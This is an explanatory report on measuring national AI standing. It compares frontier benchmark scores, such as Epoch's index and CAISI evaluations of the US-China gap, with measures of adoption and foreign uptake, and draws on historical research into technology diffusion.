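# Measuring National AI Position: Adoption and Diffusion Compared with Frontier Benchmarks

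## What does it mean for a country to lead in AI?

Governments, companies and researchers compare countries' standing in artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. They usually compare the test scores of the best models each country makes. A rival method is to compare how many people use AI and whose AI they use. A model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text, and often images and sound, to answer questions, write, program computers and carry out tasks. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models.

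In 2026, frontier capability and adoption produce different leaders. American labs make the most capable models, and Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three "frontier champions" in the United States. Yet Microsoft (2026) ranks the United States only 21st by the share of working-age people who use AI, with the United Arab Emirates first. Chinese models lead among those that anyone may download, with 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the leading platform for sharing models, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*. It is less clear which of these measures best indicates a country's power to affect other countries.

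### Models, benchmarks and tokens

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until its output is good. The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given date, so a frontier model may be ordinary a year later.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. The tasks may be mathematics problems with known answers, software faults to repair, or web pages to build, which people judge without knowing which model made them. A score covers only those tasks, so the choice of tasks can change which model ranks first. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, outperformed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that visitors see), according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). But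 Fable 5 was well ahead of K3 on professional knowledge work in the results in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). One remedy is to combine many benchmarks into a single scale, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does.

Models also differ in who holds their weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls or authorises, and users reach the model through an app or a paid interface that lets their own software send it requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download them, run the model without paying a fee per use, and train it further for their own purposes, such as translating into a language the original handled badly. A model produced by this further training is called a derivative model.

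Mozilla checked sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI asks for. Users can therefore modify these models but cannot rebuild them from scratch.

Most American frontier labs sell closed models, while most Chinese labs publish open-weight ones. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) treats this difference as central to the competition between the two countries. The difference reflects business choices and has exceptions. Google, for example, sells the closed Gemini models but also publishes an open-weight family, Gemma. Comparing open and closed models is therefore a rough, and sometimes misleading, way to compare China and the United States.

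The last basic term is the token, the unit of text that models read and write. In English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word. Developers price their models by the token, and analysts count tokens to estimate how much work a model does. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on a Hugging Face survey, the list price for a million tokens of output is $4.40 for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese lab Zhipu, and $50 for Claude Fable 5. Token counts therefore measure volume, but not what the work was worth or what anyone paid for it.

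### Three things a ranking may measure

Countries can be ranked in AI by the capability of the best model each country's labs have made, by domestic adoption, or by foreign uptake. Domestic adoption is how widely and intensively people and firms inside a country use AI, whoever made it. Foreign uptake is how widely people and firms in other countries use or build on that country's AI.

Three imaginary countries have different strengths in AI. Avaria has a lab whose closed model beats every other, but most Avarians distrust AI and don't use it. Belmark has no lab, but its schools, banks and ministries use foreign models all day. Corland's best model is somewhat weaker than Avaria's, but Corland's lab publishes the weights, and developers all over the world build on them.

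| | Avaria | Belmark | Corland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks its best model solves, out of 100 | 90 | no model | 80 |
| Share of its adults who use AI | 30% | 70% | 15% |
| Share of new models abroad that build on its models | 10% | 0% | 50% |

Each country tops one row. A newspaper in any of the three capitals could report, truthfully, that the nation leads the world in AI.

People most often confuse the second and third rows with each other, because the word "diffusion" covers both. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first makers to the people, firms and governments that use it, wherever those users are. Suppose a hospital in Belmark adapts Corland's model to draft letters to patients. Belmark's domestic adoption and Corland's foreign uptake both rise, but Corland's domestic adoption does not change. The hospital saves its doctors some time, while Corland gains a user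 abroad and perhaps some hold over that user.

South Korea is a real example of this. Ma (2026), *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports a study by the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Developers had built 49.3 percent of them on Chinese models, 35.9 percent on American models and 14.9 percent on South Korean ones. All of this is South Korean activity, but nearly half of it is also foreign uptake of Chinese AI, and more than a third is foreign uptake of American AI.

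Counts of downloads and derivatives leave out closed models almost entirely, because nobody outside the developer can download one. A bank in Seoul that pays OpenAI by the token adds to foreign uptake of American models but not to these counts. China's lead in downloads therefore covers only part of foreign uptake and does not show which country is ahead overall.

Capability can also be measured in more than one way. A ranking by each country's best model ignores the rest of its models and labs, and Gul contrasts the three American champions with a "rotating cast of dozens" of strong Chinese labs. A country with one superb lab could rank above a country with thirty good ones by best model, but below it by number of labs.

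### Four channels of influence

Strategic influence is a country's ability to change what other countries do. AI may add to it through four channels: economic weight, the power to cut off access, the setting of standards and defaults, and military strength.

Economic weight is the most familiar form of national power. A country with a large and productive economy can offer others markets, loans and investment, or threaten to withhold them. AI adds to this weight when domestic firms use it to produce more and when foreign customers pay for the country's AI. A country can have one of these sources of income without the other. Belmark could grow rich by using other countries' models. Even with users on every continent, Corland could earn little from them directly, because people who run an open-weight model on their own machines owe its developer no fee per use.

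The power to cut off access works as a threat only if the customer depends on the supplier, meaning that the customer would suffer from losing it and could not quickly find a substitute. Switching costs, which are the money, time and retraining needed to move to another supplier, are part of what keeps a customer dependent. The provider of a closed model can block a customer's account, which stops the customer's software from working. But the publisher of an open-weight model cannot recall files that users already have, so it can only withhold the next version or attach stricter terms to it. Countries can also apply this kind of pressure to the hardware that models run on. Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind their competitors, partly because of export controls, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

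Standards and defaults also give a country power, though less visibly. A standard is a shared way of doing something, and a default is what people get when they don't choose. If most developers start from one country's models, they also adopt the software tools that fit those models, the languages the models handle well, and the original developer's judgement about which questions a model should refuse, all without any government ordering it. It is less clear how firmly such defaults hold. Munga describes Sunflower, a Ugandan language model built on Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. For newer work, Sunflower's developer used Google's Gemma because the smaller Gemma models need less computing power, fit on phones and can handle speech. In Munga's reading, African developers are choosing Chinese products for what they offer rather than aligning themselves with China.

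Raw capability matters most obviously for military strength. Armed forces and intelligence services can use AI to find weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks, sort through intercepted material and guide weapons. In April 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI able to cripple governments and businesses was close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance said, according to Axios. That danger depends on what the strongest models can do, and little on how many people use AI to write emails. But adoption still matters, because an army that has not connected a model to its own data, or trained its officers to use it, gets little from the model's high benchmark score.

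A measure predicts influence if knowing a country's position on it at one date helps forecast what that country can get others to do later. We have no reason to expect one measure to do this equally well for all four channels. Avaria might have the best tools for attacking networks and the power to shut out its few foreign customers, while Corland sets the defaults that everyone else builds around and Belmark has the fastest-growing economy. Which country is ahead would then depend on the channel.

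### The two positions

Many people in Washington equate winning the AI race with building the most advanced model, according to Munga. The magazine American Affairs similarly observes that Americans measure progress in AI by frontier benchmarks, the scale of data-centre construction, and forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across the full range of intellectual work.

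Those who define leadership by frontier capability argue that some of the most important tasks require a minimum level of capability. If a model is too weak to find an unknown flaw in a well-defended network, having a million people use it does not make up for that. Capable models also help their makers design the next ones, so a small lead today could widen until followers cannot close it. Users also tend to choose the best models, and a country that has the best one can win customers later by cutting its price or publishing an open version. That is easier than turning a large user base into the best model. On this view, wide use mostly results from leading at the frontier, so a ranking by use shows which countries led in the past.

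The opposing position is that leadership depends on whose models are most widely used. "Model performance and AGI are not the end game – diffusion is," said an interviewee in a discussion published by Harvard Kennedy School, because diffusion determines how broadly AI enters the economy and society. Proponents point out that a model creates value only when people use it. A factory or a tax office first has to buy software, retrain its staff and rearrange its work, which can take years. Much of that work does not need the best model. A rival lab may match a benchmark score fairly soon, but it cannot match millions of trained workers or thousands of existing products as quickly.

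Chan (2026), a scholar at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a powerful tool, not to reach AGI. An article in American Affairs raises the possibility that the Chinese state is sincere about this, though an American reader could see it as China making the best of second place.

This second position contains two separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The Harvard Kennedy School interviewee is talking about domestic adoption, or how deeply AI enters a country's own economy. Munga is concerned with whose models the world uses, which is foreign uptake. Belmark would be a great success if judged by domestic adoption, but would have nothing to count if judged by foreign uptake.

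Others emphasize both innovation and diffusion. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in 2025 that America must win the race in both, as Munga recounts. The US government's AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", also calls for exporting every layer of American AI technology to foreign partners.

Much of the disagreement is about how long a lead in frontier models lasts and what the leader can do in that time. If followers reliably match each new frontier model within a few months, the leader has only those months to do something others cannot, and what people build with the models afterwards matters more. If the lead grows, or if a few months are enough for a decisive step in weapons or in AI research itself, the frontier matters more. Mozilla estimates that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, while CAISI, the US government's Center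 for AI Standards and Innovation, judged in May 2026 that China's DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models.

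## How far apart are countries at the frontier, and how is the distance measured?

The estimates that China trails the United States by four months and by eight months use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another. These differences explain much of the disagreement.

### How the scores work

Once the best models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them, and testers switch to a harder one. Two models from different years may therefore have very few benchmarks in common. Epoch AI, a research group, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 benchmarks to compare such models. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams.

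Suppose one model took tests 1 and 2, and another took tests 2 and 3. They share only test 2. But with many models and many such overlaps, a statistician can estimate how hard each test is and how capable each model is at the same time. In the ECI, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model with C equal to D should score 50 percent.

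The scale has no natural zero, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2026, it scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 157.3. New results can also change existing scores. GPT-5.5 Pro rose from 159.4 in Epoch's spring analysis to 161.7 in September. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, and a specialised model can score low despite being excellent in its own field.

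Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, uses a simpler measure, the Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of benchmark scores. According to Mozilla, on 1 September 2026 closed models held the first four places and open-weight models the next four, with the best open-weight model three points behind the leader. An average is easy to understand, but it can only compare models that took the same tests, so if the company changes the tests, old and new scores can't be compared. It also matters who runs the tests. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* states that the company runs every component test itself for its indices of professional work, whereas the ECI includes some scores that developers reported about their own models.

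Other rankings rest on people's judgement. On the website LMArena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system taken from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model that is d points ahead should win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its contests. On a separate benchmark of professional knowledge work, which uses expert graders, Fable 5 leads K3 by 92 Elo points, which means it wins about 63 comparisons in 100. Votes are good evidence of what people like, and a developer can judge a web page fairly quickly. They are weaker evidence on a long proof or a legal analysis, where a confident wrong answer may win.

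METR, an American non-profit, measures how long a task a model can finish. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6 this was about 12 hours. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and put open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. In that fit, the task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). Hours of work are easier to grasp than index points, and they also show which tasks the lag affects. By Mozilla's reckoning, these are tasks of eight to twelve hours, because both kinds of model could do shorter tasks and neither could do longer ones.

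### Turning a score gap into months

Mozilla reported a gap of 5 ECI points between the best closed and open models on 1 September 2026, alongside Epoch's average gap of 8 points, or about four months, for the first five months of the year. At that rate, a 5-point gap is about two and a half months.

Four months is probably too short for an 8-point gap. It implies that the frontier rises by 24 points a year, but the frontier has risen by only 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024. At that rate, 5 points take 4.3 months and 8 points take almost seven months.

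The mismatch comes from how Epoch AI decides that a model has caught up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as level with an older leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This rule is lenient, and when Epoch instead required the open model's central score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The 8-point gap includes no such allowance for uncertainty, so dividing it by four months mixes a strict measure with a lenient one.

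Another method is to find when the frontier passed a given score, without using averages. K3's score of 157.3 falls between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2, released on 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6, released on 5 March). scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to measure the lag: count from the frontier model just below, count from the one just above, or fit a smooth line through the frontier, which scaling01 prefers. K3 came out on 16 July, so these give lags of 5.3, 4.4 and about 5.1 months, all roughly double the two and a half months that simple proportion suggests.

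The measured distance also depends on the date of the estimate. Between 16 July and 1 September, no open model overtook K3 and no closed model overtook Fable 5, so the score gap stayed at 5 points. But the lag, counted from GPT-5.4 Pro, grew from 4.4 months to almost six because time passed. The next strong open release would shorten the lag immediately, so an estimate from the week of a big Chinese launch will look better for China than one from the week before.

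Converting points to months also assumes that the frontier moves at a steady pace. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, found that capability rose linearly, even though its method uses no information about dates. But the slope can change. Before reasoning models, the frontier gained only 6 points a year, so a 5-point gap would have meant ten months.

### Why open against closed is only a rough stand-in

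Epoch's and Mozilla's four-month figures compare open models with closed ones. They describe China and the United States only when the best open model is Chinese, the best closed model is American, and China's best model is open. All three were true in the summer of 2026, when K3 led the open models, but they have not always been. In July 2024 the best open model in Epoch's scores was Llama 3.1-405B, from the American company Meta, so the gap between open and closed models was between American labs. For a week in spring 2026, China's highest-scoring model was Qwen 3.6 Plus, a closed model that Alibaba offered only through a paid interface.

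Over a longer period, the two gaps have differed. Epoch AI estimates that open models trailed closed ones by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. It estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Some of the difference may come from how Epoch counted each lag. Still, using the open-model lag as a measure of China's lag would understate it by more than half.

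### The estimates for 2026

CAISI runs Chinese models on its own servers. CAISI (2026) also uses item response theory, but treats each task, rather than each benchmark, as an exam question, and gives equal weight to five subjects. On its scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. In the spring, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, compared a newer Chinese model, from Zhipu, with older American ones.

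Chris McGuire, a fellow at an American think tank, gives another estimate in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reports figures from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, and Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

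| Estimate by | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, in China Daily | Best US and Chinese models, March 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) and its equal, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| McGuire, for the Council on Foreign Relations | China and the United States, July 2026 | 6 to 8 months |
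| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | Best US and Chinese models, after a DeepSeek release in September 2026 | About 3% |
| Zhang, in China Daily | China and the United States, October 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Hugging Face | Open and closed models, autumn 2026 | 2 to 5 months |
| Ahmed | Where Chinese models may fall to, November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

The small percentage gaps are consistent with the gaps in months. K3's ECI score was 3.2 percent below Fable 5's in September, which the lookup method converts to about five months. The percentage means very little because it depends on where the scale starts. If Epoch had set its whole scale 100 points lower, the same two models would be 8.2 percent apart.

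Percentages of tasks solved have a real zero, but they depend heavily on the test. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 1 percent below GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics problems, 7 percent below it on repairs to public software, and 47 percent below it on PortBench, which involves rewriting a program in another programming language. The mathematics result is close because the test is saturated. All five models in CAISI's table scored between 95 and 100 percent on each of its three mathematics benchmarks. An average that includes many old, easy tests will make any trailing model look close to the leader.

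The choice of tests also explains the widest disagreement about a single model. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI put it eight months behind. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, and some of them, including PortBench, are unpublished, so developers cannot train models on the questions. Epoch notes evidence that open models do worse on private tests than on public ones, and warns that its own estimate may therefore understate the gap. This makes CAISI's figure more convincing than DeepSeek's, but outsiders cannot inspect the unpublished tests, and CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China in AI.

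The gap also varies by task. K3 is strong at website code but did far worse in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. In tests on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, those American models gained the ability to run any code in an average of 20 cases, and K3 in none. For a country worried about cyberattacks, this difference matters more than the average gap across tasks.

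The general tests suggest that the best Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind the best public American ones in 2026. It is less clear whether the gap is shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for it fell from about 15 percent early in the year to 9 percent in May and, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), to 6 percent in June. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's institute saw the gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks narrow during the year. But in Epoch's general index, the gap between open and closed models was slightly wider in 2026 than its average for 2023 to 2025. Stanford and Epoch used different rankings, which is why Stanford could report that American and Chinese models had traded first place several times since early 2025 while Epoch found that every frontier model from 2023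 to the end of 2025 was American.

The outlook depends partly on access to American technology. McGuire argues that American chips and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a rival's model) help China keep its position. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the reasons Chinese labs may fall further behind. Forecasters at Sentinel give a 73 percent chance that a Chinese model will reach 160 on the ECI by March 2027. GPT-5.5 Pro passed that score in April 2026, so China could still be ten or eleven months behind even if the forecast comes true.

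### Why the scores are weak measures of countries

Small changes in how testers run a model can shift its scores by more than the reported 3 percent gap between China and the United States. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Zhipu recommends. CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 on the Chrome flaws also changed, from 21.4 percent in early July to 24 percent in the joint study with Britain later that month.

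Testers also have to choose which version of a model to test. For its capability tests, CAISI turned off the outer safeguards that make American models refuse dangerous requests, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Ordinary customers get the models with those safeguards on. The comparison is therefore a reasonable guide to what an American lab or agency could do with a model, but it may overstate what a foreign company that rents the same model could do.

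Labs also keep some of their strongest models private or share them with only a few users. Epoch AI cannot itself test a model that a company uses only internally. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, has no score in Epoch's September list. In CAISI's test on the Chrome flaws, it scored 57 percent, against 38 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 21 percent for GLM-5.2. Chinese labs may also be holding models back, but if American labs hold back more, public scores understate the American lead. The hidden part of the lead could be important if labs use their unreleased models to build the next ones.

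Assigning a model to a country takes judgement too. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner. Epoch labels most DeepMind models as both American and British in its data on the US-China gap, but as American only in its later data on open and closed models. DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro was the highest-scoring model in the world when it came out in November 2025, so whether Britain has recently shared the frontier depends on which label is used.

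The lists include few models from outside the United States and China. France's best entry in September was Mistral Medium 3.5, which scored 142.5, about the same as OpenAI's o1, released 16 months earlier. No South Korean model appears, although South Korean developers publish many on Hugging Face. They may be missing only because nobody has run enough benchmarks on them. The latest listed model from the United Arab Emirates, which leads Microsoft's ranking by use, is a small Falcon model from May 2024 that scored 109.

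## Did past powers rise by inventing technologies or by spreading them?

Modern AI is too new to show whether a country gains more power by making the best models or by using models widely, so most of the evidence has to come from older technologies. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues from history that a great power pulls ahead when it spreads a certain kind of technology through its own economy faster than its rivals do, even if someone else invented it. The book drew attention from Microsoft and the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak, according to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025).

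### Why the gains come late

The theory is about general-purpose technologies, of which electricity is the standard example. Ding describes three traits of these technologies in *China's AI Implementation Gap*: they keep improving, they come to be used in many parts of the economy, and their benefits depend on further inventions by the industries that adopt them.

The need for further inventions explains the delay. Suppose a factory owner in 1890 replaces a steam engine with one large electric motor. The machines still stand in rows along the same driveshaft, and the owner saves only a little fuel. The bigger saving comes when every machine has its own small motor, because the owner can then arrange the machines in the order of the work. But that takes cheap small motors, a new building, electricians, and a manager who thinks of the new layout. Printers, bakers and carmakers each have to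 solve their own version of the problem. The gains therefore arrive decades after the invention and in many industries, not mainly in the one that makes the motors.

Computers were also slow to raise productivity. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity boomed in the following decade.

Most of the people who do this adapting are not inventors. Ding therefore argues that the countries that benefit most are those that train many ordinary engineers and technicians and have institutions that pass new knowledge on to them. Ding calls these education and training systems "GPT skill infrastructure" (GPT here means general-purpose technology). They included mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures, in the first industrial revolution and computer science degrees in the third. In an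 interview with Kaiser Kuo, Kuo (2025), *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, Ding said that leadership depends less on brilliant Silicon Valleys than on strong channels between them and places like Iowa City.

The older theory holds that a country rises by making the breakthroughs in leading sectors, the fast-growing new industries of each era. These breakthroughs can give the country a near-monopoly on an industry, and according to the theory, the resulting profits and growth make it powerful. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From laboratory to hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary that great powers became dominant "through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

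Analysts who accept the leading-sector theory will judge countries by their patents, research spending and top companies, while those who accept Ding's theory will look at how many engineers work outside those companies and how many ordinary businesses use the technology.

### Britain, America and Japan

In the first industrial revolution, which Ding dates from 1760 to 1840, the leading sectors were cotton textiles and steam engines. The leading-sector theory predicts that Britain would rise by dominating these sectors, while Ding's theory predicts that it would rise by mechanising more of its economy than its rivals did, with gains that built up slowly. In The Wire China, Ding names cheap iron as the key technology because it made early machinery possible. Britain did pull ahead of France and the Netherlands, and in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* Ding attributes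 this to the gradual spread of iron machine-making through the whole economy, not to the cotton boom.

Both theories correctly predict that Britain would win, so this case can distinguish them only by how and when Britain grew. The next two cases are more useful because the theories predict different winners.

The new industries of the second industrial revolution, from 1870 to 1914, included chemicals and electrical equipment. Germany had the top chemists and was the classic example of a country rising through a leading sector. The United States was not at the forefront of science, and its best students went to Germany, as Ding says in ChinaFile's *US May Be Overstating China's Technological Prowess*. Anyone counting Nobel Prizes would have underestimated it. But American manufacturers used machine tools to make interchangeable parts in almost every branch of industry, and they applied basic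 chemical processes on a large scale across many industries. The United States grew faster than Britain or Germany and became the leading economy, as Ding's theory predicts.

In the third industrial revolution, Japan challenged the United States but did not overtake it. The leading-sector theory predicts that it would have, because Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other leading sectors by the 1980s. Ding argues that Japan fell short because computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, especially into services, while Japan trained fewer of the people who could have spread them.

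Oxford scholars Carl Frey and Michael Osborne argue that Japan fell short because it could not produce radical breakthroughs in computing, an explanation Ding reports but rejects. If they are right, the United States won by inventing, and analysts in the 1980s were watching the wrong industry. Japan's failure to overtake the United States cannot settle the disagreement, because both their explanation and Ding's predict it. Evidence on how widely Japanese and American firms used similar computers would be a better test.

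### The Soviet Union and China's "diffusion deficit"

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite and put the first person into orbit, but Western analysts after the Second World War overestimated its science and technology as a whole. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) uses the Soviet case to argue that assessments of a country should consider how well it spreads advances as well as how well it produces them. Soviet scientists could produce advances, but the Soviet economy was bad at spreading them across its industries. Ding calls this combination a diffusion deficit. A country that has one is less likely to keep rising than someone would expect from its inventions alone.

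Ding believes that China has a diffusion deficit too. To measure it, Ding used the 2020 Global Innovation Index from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. Ding sorted the index's indicators into an innovation group and a diffusion group, then averaged each country's world rank in each group. The innovation group includes the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms. The diffusion group includes the strength of links between businesses and universities. Ding presented the results to the US Senate's intelligence committee in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023).

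| Average world rank, 2020 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation indicators | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion indicators | 47.2 | 26.9 |

China was almost level with the United States in innovation but 20 places behind in diffusion. Ding told the senators that China was "far from being a science and technology superpower" and advised them to keep calm.

China ranks 33 places lower in diffusion than in innovation, but the method probably exaggerates this deficit. The United States also ranks 15 places lower in diffusion, although it is Ding's model of a country that spreads technology well. One likely reason is that some of the innovation indicators favour big countries. A country of a billion people is more likely to have three giant firms and three famous universities than a country of five million, even if its average firm is backward. Large countries have no such advantage in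 measures of links between businesses and universities. If we treat the American gap as normal for a very large country, China's deficit shrinks to about 18 places, which is still sizeable.

China also ranked 83rd in a 2017 United Nations index of access to computers and communications, 67 places behind the United States. In 2018 more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing (renting computing power over the internet), over twice the Chinese rate. Cloud services are one of the main ways firms get AI. Ding (2023), in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, adds that in 2018 China spent a smaller share of its income on public education than Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa, but a far larger share on research.

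Ding's evidence on how broadly each country can train AI engineers is less convincing. Ding counted universities that employ at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China in 2020–2021. But publishing at these conferences is a sign of research strength, which a college doesn't need in order to teach programmers well.

Productivity growth offers a rougher check. Total factor productivity is the part of output not explained by the amounts of labour and capital, and economists often use it as a measure of technology and efficiency. In China its growth fell from 2.8 percent a year in the decade before the global financial crisis to 0.7 percent a year between 2009 and 2018, even as China rose in research rankings. A diffusion deficit would produce this pattern, but so would wasteful building projects, which Ding also blames.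 Productivity growth also slowed in most other countries.

Nearly all these figures predate ChatGPT, so they cannot show whether China is spreading generative AI badly. Ding's 2023 testimony also said that China trailed its competitors in language models by "years, not months". By 2026 the gap on general tests was roughly four to eight months. Ding's judgement was about invention, so its failure does not refute the diffusion deficit, but his advice to keep calm relied partly on it.

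In October 2025, Ding still considered the United States well placed to win what he called the AI diffusion race, and criticised American policymakers for worrying too much about inventions leaking to China. People who now cite the importance of diffusion as a reason to think that China is winning are using Ding's theory to reach a different conclusion from his. They may be right about China, but they need newer evidence on how widely Chinese firms use AI.

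### How economists measure the spread

Economists have measured the spread of technology across many more countries than Ding's cases cover. They often start from the S-shaped curve that Zvi Griliches used in 1957 to describe how American farmers took up hybrid maize. Few people adopt a new technology at first, because few have seen it work. Adoption then speeds up as users learn from each other, and it slows when most of the likely users already have it. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

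share of users in year t = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

K is the share at which adoption levels off, m is the year when it reaches half that level, and b sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose 80 percent of a country's firms will eventually adopt a machine, half of those firms have it by year 15, and b is 0.3. A second country follows the same curve ten years later.

| Year | Early country | Late country |
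|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 40% | 4% |
| 25 | 76% | 40% |
| 35 | 80% | 76% |

Between years 15 and 25 the countries differ greatly, but by year 35 the gap has almost closed. The late country produces less for a decade or two, after which the delay matters little unless the early country has used the time to gain a lasting advantage.

The curve also shows why early adoption figures are poor forecasts. In a hypothetical third country, 1.9 percent of firms have the machine in year 5, half the early country's share. That country may be less than two and a half years behind and heading for the same 80 percent, or on the same schedule and heading for only 40 percent. Growth rates in the first few years are almost the same in both cases. Rankings of countries by AI use in 2026 have this problem wherever adoption is still early on the curve.

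*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. Differences in adoption accounted for at least 25 percent of differences in income per person between countries.

A later study, *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption*, separates how late a technology arrives in a country from how much people use it afterwards. Two countries may both have had electricity for a century, but one may use ten times as much of it per person, a difference that counting users misses. The study notes that measures which include the amount of use do not follow the logistic curve. But the curves for different countries still look similar in shape. A late start shifts a country's curve to the right,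 and lighter use shifts it down.

Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, found that over two centuries poor countries began to get new technologies sooner after rich ones, but the gap in how intensively they use those technologies widened. Delays in adoption explain a significant part of the growing income gap in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity of use explain its growth in the twentieth.

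The study found an average adoption delay of 130 years for the mechanical spindles of 1779, according to Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018). *Technologies and their diffusion* (2018) quotes the study's findings that the average delay for all the technologies was 42 years and that non-Western countries used them 47 percent as intensively as Western countries. A later WIPO paper, *How do new technologies diffuse*, added newer digital and energy technologies and got similar results, with an average delay of 41 years and a relative intensity of 53 percent in developing countries.

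Comin and Mestieri report that average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the non-Western average in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Differences in technology adoption account for about 75 percent of that divergence. On a simple reading, these differences alone would have raised the ratio from 1.9 to between 5 and 6.

The 75 percent is consistent with the 25 percent in the earlier study. Comin and Hobijn were explaining differences in income levels and looked only at delays. Comin and Mestieri were explaining how the gap grew over 180 years, and they also included intensity of use, which mattered more than delays.

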